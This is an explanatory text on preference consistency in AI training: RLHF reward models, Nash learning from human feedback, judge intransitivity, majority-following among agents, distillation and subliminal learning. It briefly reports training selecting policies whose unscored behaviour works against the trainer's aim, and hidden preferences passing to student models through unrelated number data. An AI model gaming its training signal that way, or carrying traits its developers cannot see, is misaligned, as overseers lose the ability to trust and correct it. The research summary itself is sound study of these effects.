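These models are deliberately artificial, because the first stage of training tied helpfulness under one label to refusal under the other. Ordinary models probably carry over more of what they learn, and the experiments don't show how often such failures occur. But they do show that training can select a policy for its scored behaviour even when the policy's unscored behaviour works against the trainer's aim.

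The unscored behaviour can be inconsistent too. Suppose a trainer rewards a model for choosing apples over oranges and oranges over pears, but never has it choose between apples and pears. The model starts as a mixture of three fixed policies. The first makes both scored choices correctly and would also choose apples over pears. The second also makes both correctly but would choose pears over apples, which completes a cycle. The third gets both wrong.

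| Policy | Share at the start | Share under the replicator equation | Share under the plain policy gradient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct, transitive | 20% | 40% | 17% |
| Correct, cyclic | 30% | 59% | 82% |
| Wrong | 50% | 1% | 1% |

The last two columns show the shares once training has reduced the wrong policy to 1%. Under the replicator equation, the ratio between the two correct policies never changes, because they earn the same reward. Barzdukas and colleagues proved that under the plain policy gradient, the ratio between two equally good policies shifts toward whichever starts out more common. The cyclic policy started out more common here, so training made the model less transitive even as its reward approached the maximum.

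## Training on pairwise judgements

A trainer can score a program by running tests on it, but no test measures the quality of a condolence letter. People can still say which of two letters they prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on such judgements, and another model can also make them.

Of the ways to train an AI model, this one is closest to Cubitt and Sugden's process, because it starts from pairwise comparisons and there is no score until the trainer constructs one. Let M(y,z) be the probability that the judge prefers response y to response z, minus the probability of the reverse. A policy gives each possible response some probability, so it is a prospect whose consequences are responses. Policy π's average margin over policy ρ is

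M(π,ρ) = Σ_y Σ_z π(y) ρ(z) M(y,z)

This is the formula for ψ(p,q), with the judge's margins replacing the differences between switching probabilities. The judge's preferences between policies are therefore SSB preferences, which can violate transitivity and independence. Unlike free copying, this training uses a judge outside the population, but the judge provides only comparisons.

### Turning comparisons into a score

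The usual method has three steps, which Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, set out as follows.

1. A judge sees two responses to the same prompt and picks one.
2. The trainer fits a reward model, which gives each response y a score r(y), to the judge's picks.
3. The trainer trains the policy to raise its expected score, minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model as it was before this step.

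The reward model normally relies on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(judge prefers y to z) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(z) − r(y)))

A response that scores 1 point higher than its rival should win 73% of the time. The trainer looks for the scores that make the recorded picks most probable. Elo ratings for chess players use the same formula in different units.

This model always gives a transitive ranking, whatever picks the trainer collects. It predicts that y beats z more than half the time only if r(y) is greater than r(z), and fixed scores cannot produce a cycle. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls this a decisive disadvantage, because real feedback may contain cycles. Direct preference optimization, a popular method that skips the separate reward model, derives its training objective from the same formula and so makes the same assumption.

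Apart from the penalty, step 3 ranks policies by expected score. This is von Neumann and Morgenstern's formula with r as the utility function, so the trainer's ranking of policies satisfies all four axioms, even if the judge's preferences do not.

A policy with a higher expected score can still lose most comparisons, even when the Bradley-Terry model describes the judge perfectly. Suppose a cautious policy always gives a response with a score of 3, while a risky one gives a response with a score of 10 in 40% of cases and 0 otherwise. The risky policy has the higher expected score, 4 against 3, but the judge prefers the cautious policy's response 57% of the time. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) also point out in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that maximizing the score can conflict with winning comparisons. The conflict disappears if the policy can learn to give the best response every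 time.

### When the judgements form a cycle

Annotators with consistent rankings can produce a cycle when their judgements are pooled. Suppose three groups of annotators rank three responses in the same orders as the rules in Urbano and Wang's three contexts, and the group sizes match the frequencies of the contexts. If each annotator follows her ranking 24% of the time and otherwise picks at random, the pairwise margins equal the entries of the three-rule matrix.

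| Response | Margin over 1 | Margin over 2 | Margin over 3 | Total | Fitted score | Maximal lottery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | – | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.04 | 0 | 1/6 |
| 2 | −0.12 | – | 0.04 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 0.08 | −0.04 | – | 0.04 | 0 | 1/2 |

The scores are fitted on the assumption that each pair is compared equally often. They rank response 2 last, although the maximal lottery makes it twice as likely to be chosen as response 1.

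Halpern and colleagues explain why the scores rank responses by their average win rates. At the best fit, each response's average predicted win rate equals its average observed win rate, and a higher score always means a higher predicted average. Voting theorists call a response's average win rate its Borda score.

It counts all opponents equally, whereas the maximal lottery gives weight to response 2 because nothing else beats response 3. If the penalty is weak and the reference policy gives the responses equal probability, training on the fitted scores produces an even mix of responses 1 and 3. Response 3 beats that mix in 52% of comparisons, while no response beats the maximal lottery.

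The fitted ranking also depends on which pairs the trainer happens to collect.

| Comparisons collected | Order of the fitted scores |
| --- | --- |
| All three pairs, equally often | 1 and 3 tie, then 2 |
| Only 1 with 2, and 2 with 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Only 2 with 3, and 3 with 1 | 2, 3, 1 |
| Only 3 with 1, and 1 with 2 | 3, 1, 2 |
| All three pairs, keeping only the majority's pick | All three tie |

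Any of the three responses can therefore come first even though the annotators' preferences stay the same. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) makes this point with a similar cycle, in which leaving one of the three pairs out of the dataset produces a policy that always gives the same response. The last row matters because, according to Halpern and colleagues, many developers reduce each pair to a majority vote before fitting the scores.

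### Training towards an equilibrium

Munos and colleagues propose Nash learning from human feedback. The trainer fits a preference model that takes two responses and predicts how often the judge prefers one to the other. The model can represent a cycle because it doesn't have to score each response separately. Two policies then play a zero-sum game in which each responds to the prompt and the preferred response wins. The trainer looks for the Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. For a single prompt with a finite list of responses, this policy is the maximal lottery.

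Munos and colleagues illustrate the difference with three groups of people, each of which cares about only one pair of responses. Suppose 32% prefer response 2 to response 1, 34% prefer 1 to 3, and 34% prefer 3 to 2. Training on a fitted score produces a policy that always gives response 1. If the first group grows to 34% and the others each shrink to 33%, the policy always gives response 2 instead. The equilibrium hardly changes, giving each response a probability between 32% and 34% in both cases.

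#### Why plain updates cycle

A simple form of self-play applies the Hedge algorithm to each response's win rate against the current policy. With tiny steps, this follows the copying equation, so the policy circles the equilibrium, but with larger steps it spirals away. Only the policy's average over time converges, and using that average requires storing many past versions of the policy. Munos and colleagues note that this takes too much memory when each version is a large language model.

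A penalty for leaving the reference policy fixes this. Each player loses τ times the relative entropy of its policy with respect to the reference policy μ, the same measure that compared investors' bets with the true probabilities. For tiny steps, the logarithm of π(y) then changes at the rate

win rate of y against π − τ ln(π(y)/μ(y)) + a constant

where the constant keeps the probabilities adding up to one. The new term lowers the probability of responses that have become more common than in the reference policy and raises the probability of those that have become rarer. Near the equilibrium, this shrinks the policy's distance from it by a factor of e^(−τ) per unit of time. Random mutation had a similar effect in Brandl and Brandt's model.

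The penalty also guarantees a unique equilibrium. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains that the penalty makes each player's objective strictly concave in that player's own policy, so each player has only one best reply to the other's policy. For the three responses above and a reference policy that gives each the same probability, the equilibrium is as follows.

| Weight of the penalty, τ | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Distance left after one small loop |
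| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 17% | 33% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 17% | 32% | 51% | 73% |
| 0.01 | 22% | 26% | 51% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 35% | 29% | 36% | Almost none |

A heavier penalty makes the policy settle faster, but closer to the reference policy and further from the maximal lottery. At τ = 0.01 this drawback is small, since response 3 beats the resulting mix in only 50.4% of comparisons.

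Steps of realistic size can still overshoot. Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, trains the policy against a blend of itself and the reference policy. They prove that the latest policy, not just the average, converges to the equilibrium, with a relative entropy of at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)) after T steps. This guarantee is weak when the penalty is light. With τ = 0.01, it takes about 800,000 steps to ensure a relative entropy below 0.1, though training may get there much sooner. The proof also assumes a separate adjustable probability for each response, which a neural network doesn't have. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) addresses overshooting differently, by taking a trial step, computing the update at the new point, and applying it from the old one.

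Munos and colleagues tested several versions on a summarization task, with a large language model as the judge. Against a model trained on a fitted score, the best Nash-MD model won 60% of comparisons and a model trained by self-play won 49%. They warn that these results don't show which approach is better, because they also depend on how good the learned reward and preference models are.

#### A stable mix instead of a ranking

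The equilibrium is stable, but its probabilities do not rank the responses. Response 2 has twice the probability of response 1 in the maximal lottery, even though response 1 beats it by the largest margin in the table. If that margin doubled to 0.24, the probability of response 1 would fall from 1/6 to 1/9. This is because the larger margin would make response 2 less likely, and response 2 is the one that beats response 3, so response 3 would gain probability instead.

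*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) recovers a partial ranking by computing a maximal lottery, removing every option it gives a positive probability, and repeating with the rest. This ranks groups of options, and the three responses here would all be in one group.

The settled policy can still be described as if it came from training on a fixed score. With the penalty, the equilibrium is exactly the policy that such training would produce if each response's score were its win rate against the equilibrium policy. An observer who saw only the final policy could not tell which form of training had produced it. But these scores have the same weakness as Alós-Ferrer and Nermuth's fitted utilities. They depend on the population of responses, so adding another response can change the scores of all the others.

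### How often judges' preferences form cycles

How much this matters depends on how common cycles are. Brandl and colleagues cite a review of 37 studies from 1955 to 2009, which concluded that majority cycles among people are possible but probably not widespread. Those studies mostly concern elections with a few candidates, whereas a language model can give an enormous number of responses.

Evidence from training data is harder to interpret. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined two datasets of human ratings and found that the typical annotator treats similar prompts inconsistently. This inconsistency could make a reward model unreliable, but it does not measure how often preferences form cycles. Finding a cycle requires judgements on all three pairs among the same three responses, and most datasets cover only a small fraction of the possible pairs.

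Some datasets cannot contain individual cycles. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, collected 1.3 million human comparisons of long answers, most derived from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange. In the vote-based comparisons, an answer counts as preferred if it has a higher vote total than an older answer. Because totals are numbers, comparisons based on a single snapshot of them are always transitive, even if the voters' preferences are not.

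Researchers can ask model judges to compare every pair of responses. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had two models judge three other models' responses to each instruction in a standard test set. They asked about each pair twice in each order and averaged the results to limit the effect of presentation order. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were intransitive for 4% to 8% of instructions, depending on which three models it compared, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's for 21% to 23%. A judge that tossed a coin for each pair would be intransitive 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo did little better than chance.

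GPT-4-Turbo produced the most cycles when the three models were about equally good. Chance can easily reverse small margins, and Munos and colleagues' results contain a cycle with two such margins. Their score-trained model beat the self-play model, which beat one of the Nash-MD models, which beat the score-trained model, but two of the three win rates were only 50.1%.

Cycles can also be concentrated in a few cases. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) had four models compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. Depending on the model, 33% to 50% of documents had at least one cycle. Eight summaries form 56 triples, so if cycles were spread evenly, an average rate of about 1% of triples would be enough to explain this. But for one document, Mistral Small produced cycles in 17 of the 56 triples (30%), out of a maximum of 20 possible with eight summaries.

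Better judges usually produce fewer cycles. In *Who can we trust?* (2026), judges' estimated reliability correlated strongly with how rarely they produced cycles. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that GPT-4o was less intransitive than the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. However, it also found that judges that reasoned step by step before comparing two responses were both more accurate and more intransitive. Many of these judges are old, and newer ones may produce fewer cycles on the same responses, but they may also have to compare responses that are closer in quality.

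A judge can also be transitive and still unreliable. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) give the example of a judge that picks a random ranking for each run and answers every comparison accordingly. It never produces a cycle within a run, but its rankings are unrelated across runs. They also had three models prioritize homeless households for services and emergency patients for treatment. Llama produced the fewest cycles, but Qwen's rankings were the most stable from run to run.

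### Whether to keep a single score

Good judges produce few cycles, which is a reason to keep a single score. Averaging reduces cycles further. Xu and colleagues found none among 20 models when they averaged GPT-4-Turbo's judgements over all instructions. They then fitted Bradley-Terry scores to every pair, instead of comparing each model only with a fixed baseline. This raised their ranking's correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, from 95.0% to 96.4%, which suggests that comparing too few pairs did more harm than reducing the results to a single score.

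Developers can also look for cycles before training. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) treats the Bradley-Terry model as a smooth approximation to partly intransitive data, and corrects or gives less weight to comparisons that form cycles. This makes sense if the cycles are mistakes, but if they come from groups that disagree, as in the three-response example, the choice of correction determines which group's preferences are overridden.

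Halpern and colleagues give further reasons to doubt the score, some of which apply even without cycles. One is that near-duplicates, which language models produce easily, can change which response ranks first. In the three-response example, adding a copy of response 2 puts response 1 first, while adding a copy of response 1 puts response 3 first. Lanctot and colleagues show that duplicates also distort predictions for a transitive set of players. If A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% and A beats C 90%, then ten copies of B lower the Elo prediction for A against C to 63%. A maximal lottery divides an option's probability among its exact copies, although near-copies can affect it too.

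A reward model also has to generalize from the responses in its data. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that a reward model with a linear scoring rule can rank two responses in the wrong order even when every annotator agrees which is better. They also compare how much average utility each method can lose in the worst case if annotators' picks follow the Bradley-Terry formula but their utilities differ. When the picks depend strongly on utility, training on the score without a penalty has a worst-case loss at least about twice that of the maximal lottery, which does as well as any method can with the same data. But the Borda score favours responses that most people find acceptable, which may be what a developer wants from a model with many users.

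Maximal lotteries have their own weakness, which is that a small change in the mix of users can change the lottery sharply. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two groups of users who compare three models. English speakers prefer model 1 to both others and model 2 to model 3. Spanish speakers prefer 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1, which forms a cycle. All the margins within each group are 0.6. If 49% of users speak English, the maximal lottery gives models 1 and 3 a probability of 49.5% each. If 51% do, model 1 becomes a Condorcet winner and gets a probability of 100%. The Bradley-Terry ranking is 1, 2, 3 in both cases. So the pattern in Munos and colleagues' example, where the equilibrium moved smoothly while the score-trained policy jumped, does not hold in general.

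A lottery also represents disagreement only when the disagreement produces a cycle. On votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), the maximal lottery put all its weight on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did much worse with some language groups than with others. Khalaf and colleagues instead choose the lottery that gives the best result for the group that fares worst under it, which spreads the weight over four models. This raises the win rate in the groups that had fared worst and modestly lowers it in those that had fared best.

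A compromise is to keep a score and add a separate component for cycles. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) tested preference models on artificial data in which one response beats three others, and those three form a cycle. A single score can get at most five of the six pairs right. Models that can represent cycles first learned which response was best, reaching 75% accuracy, and then learned the cycle. The model with separate components learned the best response faster and ended up more accurate than one without that separation.

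## Language models that copy one another without reward

Language models can influence one another even when no judge compares their answers. A model may copy the choices of other models when they appear in its context, or a developer may train it on text another model wrote. Text in the context affects a model only while it is there, whereas training changes the model's weights and so affects all its later answers. Both can make models more alike, but models that agree may still have inconsistent preferences.

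### A group that follows its majority

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2026), in *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*, studied copying through reading, with ten models from the Claude, GPT and Llama families. The preprint, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024), gives the procedure:

1. A group of agents, all running on the same model, starts evenly split between two arbitrary options, the letters k and z.
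2. The researchers pick one agent at random and show it the current option of every other agent, under random names.
3. They ask which option it wants to support, and its answer becomes its new option.
4. They repeat this until the group is unanimous or time runs out.

The agents have no memory, and the list leaves out the chosen agent's own current option. The prompt calls the other agents "friends", but it offers no reward and doesn't mention agreement.

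Let m be the margin, meaning k's share of the group minus z's share. The probability that an agent picks k is close to

½ [1 + tanh(βm)]

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number β is the model's majority force. At β = 0 the agent answers at random, and at high values it nearly always joins the majority. Physicists use the same formula for a simple magnet in which each atom tends to line up with the average direction of the others.

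In a large group, m changes at the rate tanh(βm) − m, so it comes to rest where

m = tanh(βm)

Suppose 55% of agents support k, so m = 0.1. At β = 1.5, the next agent picks k with probability 57.4%, which is more than k's current share, so the majority grows. At β = 0.5, the probability is only 52.5%, so the majority shrinks. For small margins, tanh(βm) is nearly βm, so a small majority grows only when β is above 1, and no majority lasts when β is below 1.

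| Majority force β | Settled margin | Share of the larger side | Largest group likely to become unanimous |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 or less | 0 | 50% | A few agents |
| 1.5 | 0.86 | 93% | 20 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 98% | 55 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 99.7% | 400 |

The last column follows from the preprint's estimate that a group of N agents needs a β of about ½ ln N to become unanimous in a reasonable time. At that value, the equation predicts about one dissenter on average, which soon switches by chance. In a much larger group with the same β, many dissenters would have to switch at nearly the same time, so the expected time to unanimity grows exponentially with N.

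A group of 50 therefore needs a β of about 2. The majority force also weakens as the group grows, which limits how large a group of each model can be and still agree. ScienceAlert reports limits of around 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 or more for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents still reached agreement in a group of 1,000, the largest size tested. By these estimates, 50 agents can readily agree if they run on GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but not if they run on Llama 3 70B.

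GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku did not follow the majority even in groups of 20, although they could identify it. When asked for the most frequent letter in a list of 51, both models answered correctly 95% of the time. Their accuracy fell to 84% and 76% when the lists were close to evenly split. Prompt wording also mattered, at least for Llama 3 70B, which behaved very differently under two of five similar prompts.

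All ten models date from 2023 or the first half of 2024, so the size limits are out of date. More capable models generally had higher limits, which suggests that current models could agree in larger groups, but the experiment can't show how much larger.

### Popularity instead of outcomes

In Cubitt and Sugden's free copying, popularity by itself gives an option no advantage. More agents meet its users, but it also has more users who might leave, and the two effects cancel out. Let x be the share of agents that use k. The two processes then follow different equations:

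Free copying: dx/dt = x(1 − x) ψ(k,z)

Majority following: dx/dt = ½ [1 + tanh(β(2x − 1))] − x

If k and z yield the same outcomes, ψ is zero and a 55/45 split doesn't change under free copying, but it grows to 93/7 under majority following with β = 1.5. If k yields more attractive outcomes, it takes over under free copying even when it starts with 30% of the population. Under majority following, k shrinks from that 30% to 7%, because outcomes don't affect copying.

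The option that gets ahead therefore wins. The groups in the experiment started evenly split, so chance decided which option got ahead. The researchers also swapped the two letters at random between steps to cancel any bias toward either one, so k and z should each win about half the time. If one group settles unanimously on k, that doesn't help predict what a new group of the same agents would choose.

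Groups of language models that copy one another can each reach full agreement and still make choices that are inconsistent with one another. Suppose one group chooses between A and B, another between B and C, and a third between C and A. If each group becomes unanimous and either option is equally likely to win, there are eight equally likely sets of results. Two of these are cycles, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, so the groups produce a cycle a quarter of the time, as often as a judge that tosses a coin for each pair. With five options and a separate group for each of the ten pairs, 12% of the possible sets of results fit a ranking.

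### When the models already lean one way

The even odds are partly a product of the design, since most real options mean something to a model. In the preprint, models preferred "yes" to "no" so strongly that swapping the names no longer cancelled the effect. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, ran a similar experiment with nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, including mandatory or voluntary voting and tea or coffee. They added a lean, h, to the formula:

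½ [1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

An agent with h = 0.2 that sees an even split answers as a neutral agent would if it saw a 60/40 split in favour of the first opinion. If the lean is strong enough, the favoured opinion wins from any starting point. Otherwise the group can get stuck on the opinion its members lean against. For β above 1, this can happen when the size of h is below

√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β)

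where artanh is the inverse of tanh. At β = 2 this limit is about 0.27. With h = 0.2, a large group gets stuck if more than about 71% of its agents start with the disfavoured opinion, and about 94% of them then hold it. If fewer start with it, the favoured opinion wins.

In groups of 50 agents running on Gemma 3 27B, the starting split affected the outcome for some pairs of opinions but not others. From an even split, groups always moved toward "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification". When 70% of agents started with "biological sex classification", some groups moved to each opinion, and when 90% did, nearly all groups stayed with it. Groups chose "renewable energy" over "fossil fuels" from every starting point. The researchers estimated that groups could get stuck on more than 60% of the opinion pairs for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for a Gemini 2.5 Flash model and about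 30% for GPT-5 Mini.

Temporary pressure can have a lasting effect. In one test, the researchers added 35 agents that never changed their opinion to a group of 50 and later removed them. The group kept the new opinion, although none of its members could remember the agents that had caused the change. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues call such a state misaligned, meaning that it goes against the group's own leaning, not necessarily against human values. Conformity may also override knowledge. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) reports follow-up work in which models conformed to incorrect answers.

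An opinion that wins from every starting point reflects a preference that would recur in a new run, but that preference comes from a lean the model had before it saw any peers. When the lean is weaker, copying can hide it. Even if every agent leans toward A over B, B over C and A over C, groups with different histories could agree on A over B, B over C and C over A. The experiment couldn't detect such a cycle because each pair it tested consisted of two opposed positions on a separate issue.

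### When matching earns points

A group can also develop a recurring preference that its members don't show on their own. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) had 24 agents play a naming game. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of ten letters as a name. Both gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw only its own last five interactions and wasn't told about a wider population.

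Groups running on three of the four models agreed on one name within about 15 rounds, while groups running on Llama 2 took longer. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement. Agents earned the same points for matching on any name, so the points explain why they agreed but not which name won. Some names won much more often than others, even in groups whose members had shown no bias in their first choices.

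Ashery and colleagues traced this bias in a version with only two names, Q and M, played by Llama 3.1 70B agents. In the first interaction, agents chose M 50.8% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from an even split. They nearly always kept their name after a match and switched after a mismatch. By the third interaction, they chose M 56% of the time.

The difference came from how agents responded to mixed experience. An agent that had played M while its partner played Q, and then Q while its partner played M, chose M next 85% of the time. After the same history with the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time. Testing only the agent's first choice would not have revealed this asymmetry. Each further match on M then made agents more likely to choose M, until the whole group used it.

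Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, extended this to much larger groups. They recorded each model's answer probabilities for every possible memory and ran simulations from those probabilities, using four models and eleven pairs of words. Interaction could amplify a model's initial preference, create one where there was none, or reverse it. Llama 3.1, for example, initially preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more leaned towards "gay".

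Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. The group needed only two agents for one combination of model and word pair, but about 10,000 for another. Early luck can decide which word wins in a small group, but in a large one luck averages out and even a slight bias in the agents' responses decides the outcome. In the majority-force study, larger groups had more trouble agreeing, probably because each agent had to respond to a longer list. In the naming game, an agent sees one partner at a time, whatever the group's size.

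These large groups have a preference that would recur in a new run. This preference can differ between groups whose members start out alike. Given "her" and "his", Qwen and Phi groups settled on "her" and GPT and Llama groups on "his", although the models' first choices were nearly identical. But Flint and colleagues used only two words at a time, so we can't tell from their results whether these preferences are transitive.

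### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026, provides some evidence from outside the laboratory. According to *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026), it has more than two million registered agents, which post, comment and vote in topical forums. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) describes many of them as personal assistants and coding agents that take part in Moltbook on the side.

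*MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 of these agents for a month. They converged on the norms of particular communities and objected when others broke them. Their posts also drifted from their declared personas. But this doesn't imply convergence across the platform, since each community can become more uniform while the communities grow further apart.

Agents on Moltbook also don't copy one another entirely without reward, because they can earn upvotes. *MoltNet* found that agents posted more after receiving many upvotes, and that their later posts moved further from their personas. Upvotes may therefore act as a success criterion, although the agents that award them can be influenced by what is already popular.

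Members of a community that looks uniform may not have changed their views. In an earlier simulated society of 33,299 chatbots, *Artificial intelligence chatbots mimic human collective behaviour* (He, Wallis and colleagues, 2024) found that communities formed around a common language and, among English-speaking chatbots, around similar posts. Agents can produce this pattern just by joining others who already resemble them. Agents built on the same model may also write similar posts without reading each other's.

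It is also unclear how much, if at all, Moltbook posts reflect social influence. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) asks whether the posting is meaningfully social or "largely an as-if performance", and *Let There Be Claws* (2026) warns that the platform's novelty and speed raise questions about the data's validity. *MoltNet*'s findings about norms, personas and emotions suggest that agents become more alike in how they post. Testing whether their preferences became more consistent would require offering the same agents repeated choices among at least three options.

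### Training on another model's answers

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. The student can learn from the teacher's finished answers or from the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next word. Developers often use distillation to give a small, cheap model some of the abilities of a large one.

A student that learns perfectly picks each option as often as its teacher does, so its choices are transitive if the teacher's are. If the teacher picks A over B, B over C and C over A 70% of the time each, the student learns the same cycle. Sampling many of the teacher's answers and training only on the most common one for each question would make the student choose A over B, B over C and C over A every time. Distillation can therefore make a student more consistent if its teacher is more consistent than it was,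 but distillation doesn't itself tend to remove cycles.

Training a model on several teachers with different rankings can give it cyclic preferences that none of the teachers has. Pooling the judgements of annotators who disagree can also produce a cycle.

#### Many generations without a filter

If each new model trains only on the previous model's outputs, small sampling errors add up. Suppose a model recommends tea 70% of the time and coffee otherwise, and its successor learns from 100 of its recommendations. By chance, 74 of them may be for tea, so the successor recommends tea 74% of the time. The third model learns from the successor's recommendations, so its rate will vary around 74% rather than 70%.

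In this simple case, the chance that two answers from the same model differ falls by an average of 1% per generation, so it halves in about 69 generations. Eventually the models always recommend the same drink, and the chance that it is tea equals tea's original share, 70%. Rare answers are especially likely to disappear. Researchers call this kind of loss model collapse.

The answers become more uniform but not necessarily more consistent. Suppose the first model picks A over B, B over C and A over C, each 70% of the time. Its usual choices then follow the ranking A, B, C. If the three choices drift independently until each is fixed, they form a cycle 21% of the time. In a real network, the same weights produce all three choices, so they probably wouldn't drift independently.

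Fresh human data would keep reintroducing lost answers, much as mutation did in Brandl and Brandt's urn. If a developer keeps only outputs that pass a test, the test acts as a success criterion, and the surviving answers depend on what the test rewards. Drift without a filter resembles free copying between options with ψ = 0 in a small population, where chance alone determines which option remains.

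#### Preferences hidden in unrelated data

A student model may also pick up preferences from data that never mention them. Alex Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarizes the basic experiment. The researchers prompt a teacher to be obsessed with cats, have it continue sequences of numbers, and train a student on the numbers alone. The student sometimes answers like the teacher ("Purrfect! Cats, of course!") when they later ask for its favourite animal.

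Cloud and colleagues found that the effect generally required the teacher and student to start from the same model. A short calculation shows why this matters when a teacher's trait comes from a small change to its weights. Let d be that change, and let J describe how the model's outputs on number prompts respond to its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from those of the untrained student by about Jd. A small training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by ηJᵀJd, where η is the size of the step. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's own change is

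η |Jd|²

which is never negative. Learning to match the teacher's numbers therefore doesn't move the student away from the teacher, and usually moves it closer. Since the same weights also produce answers about animals, those answers can change too. If the student starts from a different model, its weights play different roles, so matching the numbers need not have this effect.

The calculation doesn't guarantee that every trait will pass to the student. It also applies less directly to the cat experiment, where the teacher's trait came from a prompt instead of changed weights. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that leaves the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to them. The effect has appeared in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-class models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its training service works, so this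 explanation is hard to check for the GPT models.

Subliminal learning can make students resemble their teacher in ways that a developer would not notice by reading the training data. Several students trained on the same teacher's numbers might all come to prefer cats to dogs. But if the teacher also preferred dogs to owls and owls to cats, the students could pick up the whole cycle. Removing every mention of animals from the data would not reliably prevent this.

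## How consistent the choices of trained models are

A developer can look for such a cycle by offering the student the same options in different pairs. Several groups did this with language models in 2025 and 2026. They disagree about how consistent the models' choices are, largely because they used different tests.

### Forced choices, cycles and fitted utilities

Most of these tests use forced choices, in which a researcher describes two options, labels them A and B, and tells the model to answer with one letter. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked each question 20 times, ten with the options in each order, so a model that always picks the first option chooses each outcome half the time and counts as indifferent.

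The simplest measure of inconsistency is the share of triples that form a cycle. Random slips produce some cycles even if the model has a fixed ranking. If it goes against that ranking in a fraction ε of pairs, independently each time, the share of triples that cycle is

ε(1 − ε)² + ε²(1 − ε) = ε(1 − ε)

If a model slips on 1% of pairs, about 1% of triples form cycles, in which it picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. If it slips on 10% of pairs, 9% of triples do. Asking each question several times and counting only the majority answer removes most of these slips.

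Another measure is how well a utility function predicts choices that played no part in fitting it. Mazeika and colleagues gave each outcome a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The predicted probability that the model prefers x to y is then

Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. If the means are 1 and 0.4 and both standard deviations are 0.6, the model should pick x 76% of the time. Like Bradley-Terry scores, the fitted means are transitive whatever the model chose, so the fit itself proves nothing. The evidence comes from held-out pairs, which the researchers set aside and then try to predict.

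Mazeika and colleagues asked about roughly 9,000 of the 124,750 possible pairs. For GPT-4o, the fitted utilities predicted 92.0% of held-out choices, compared with 50.3% for a program that answered at random. GPT-4o also gave its more frequent answer 90.3% of the time on average, compared with 58.7% for the random program. (The random program scores above 50% here because 20 coin tosses rarely split exactly ten to ten.)

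A third kind of test improves one option and leaves the other unchanged. A model that prefers A to B should still prefer A to B after A gets better. If it prefers the improved A to the original A, and the original A to B, but B to the improved A, its preferences form a cycle.

### Whether more capable models are more consistent

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models and found that larger ones were more consistent. The rate of cycles fell below 1% for the largest models, though the reported logarithm for GPT-4o, −1.61, means about 2.5% if the base is ten. The accuracy of the fitted utilities correlated at 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The paper first appeared in February 2025, so even the strongest models it covers are now old. The outcomes being compared also differ widely in value, which makes them easier to rank consistently;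 they include receiving $5,000 and receiving a ceramic coffee mug.

*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 mostly newer models from ten providers, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model chose between two questions and then answered the one it chose. The 200 questions, 180 of them from Quora, covered ten categories such as troubleshooting and relationship advice. More capable models again produced fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67 between cycle rate and a general capability index.

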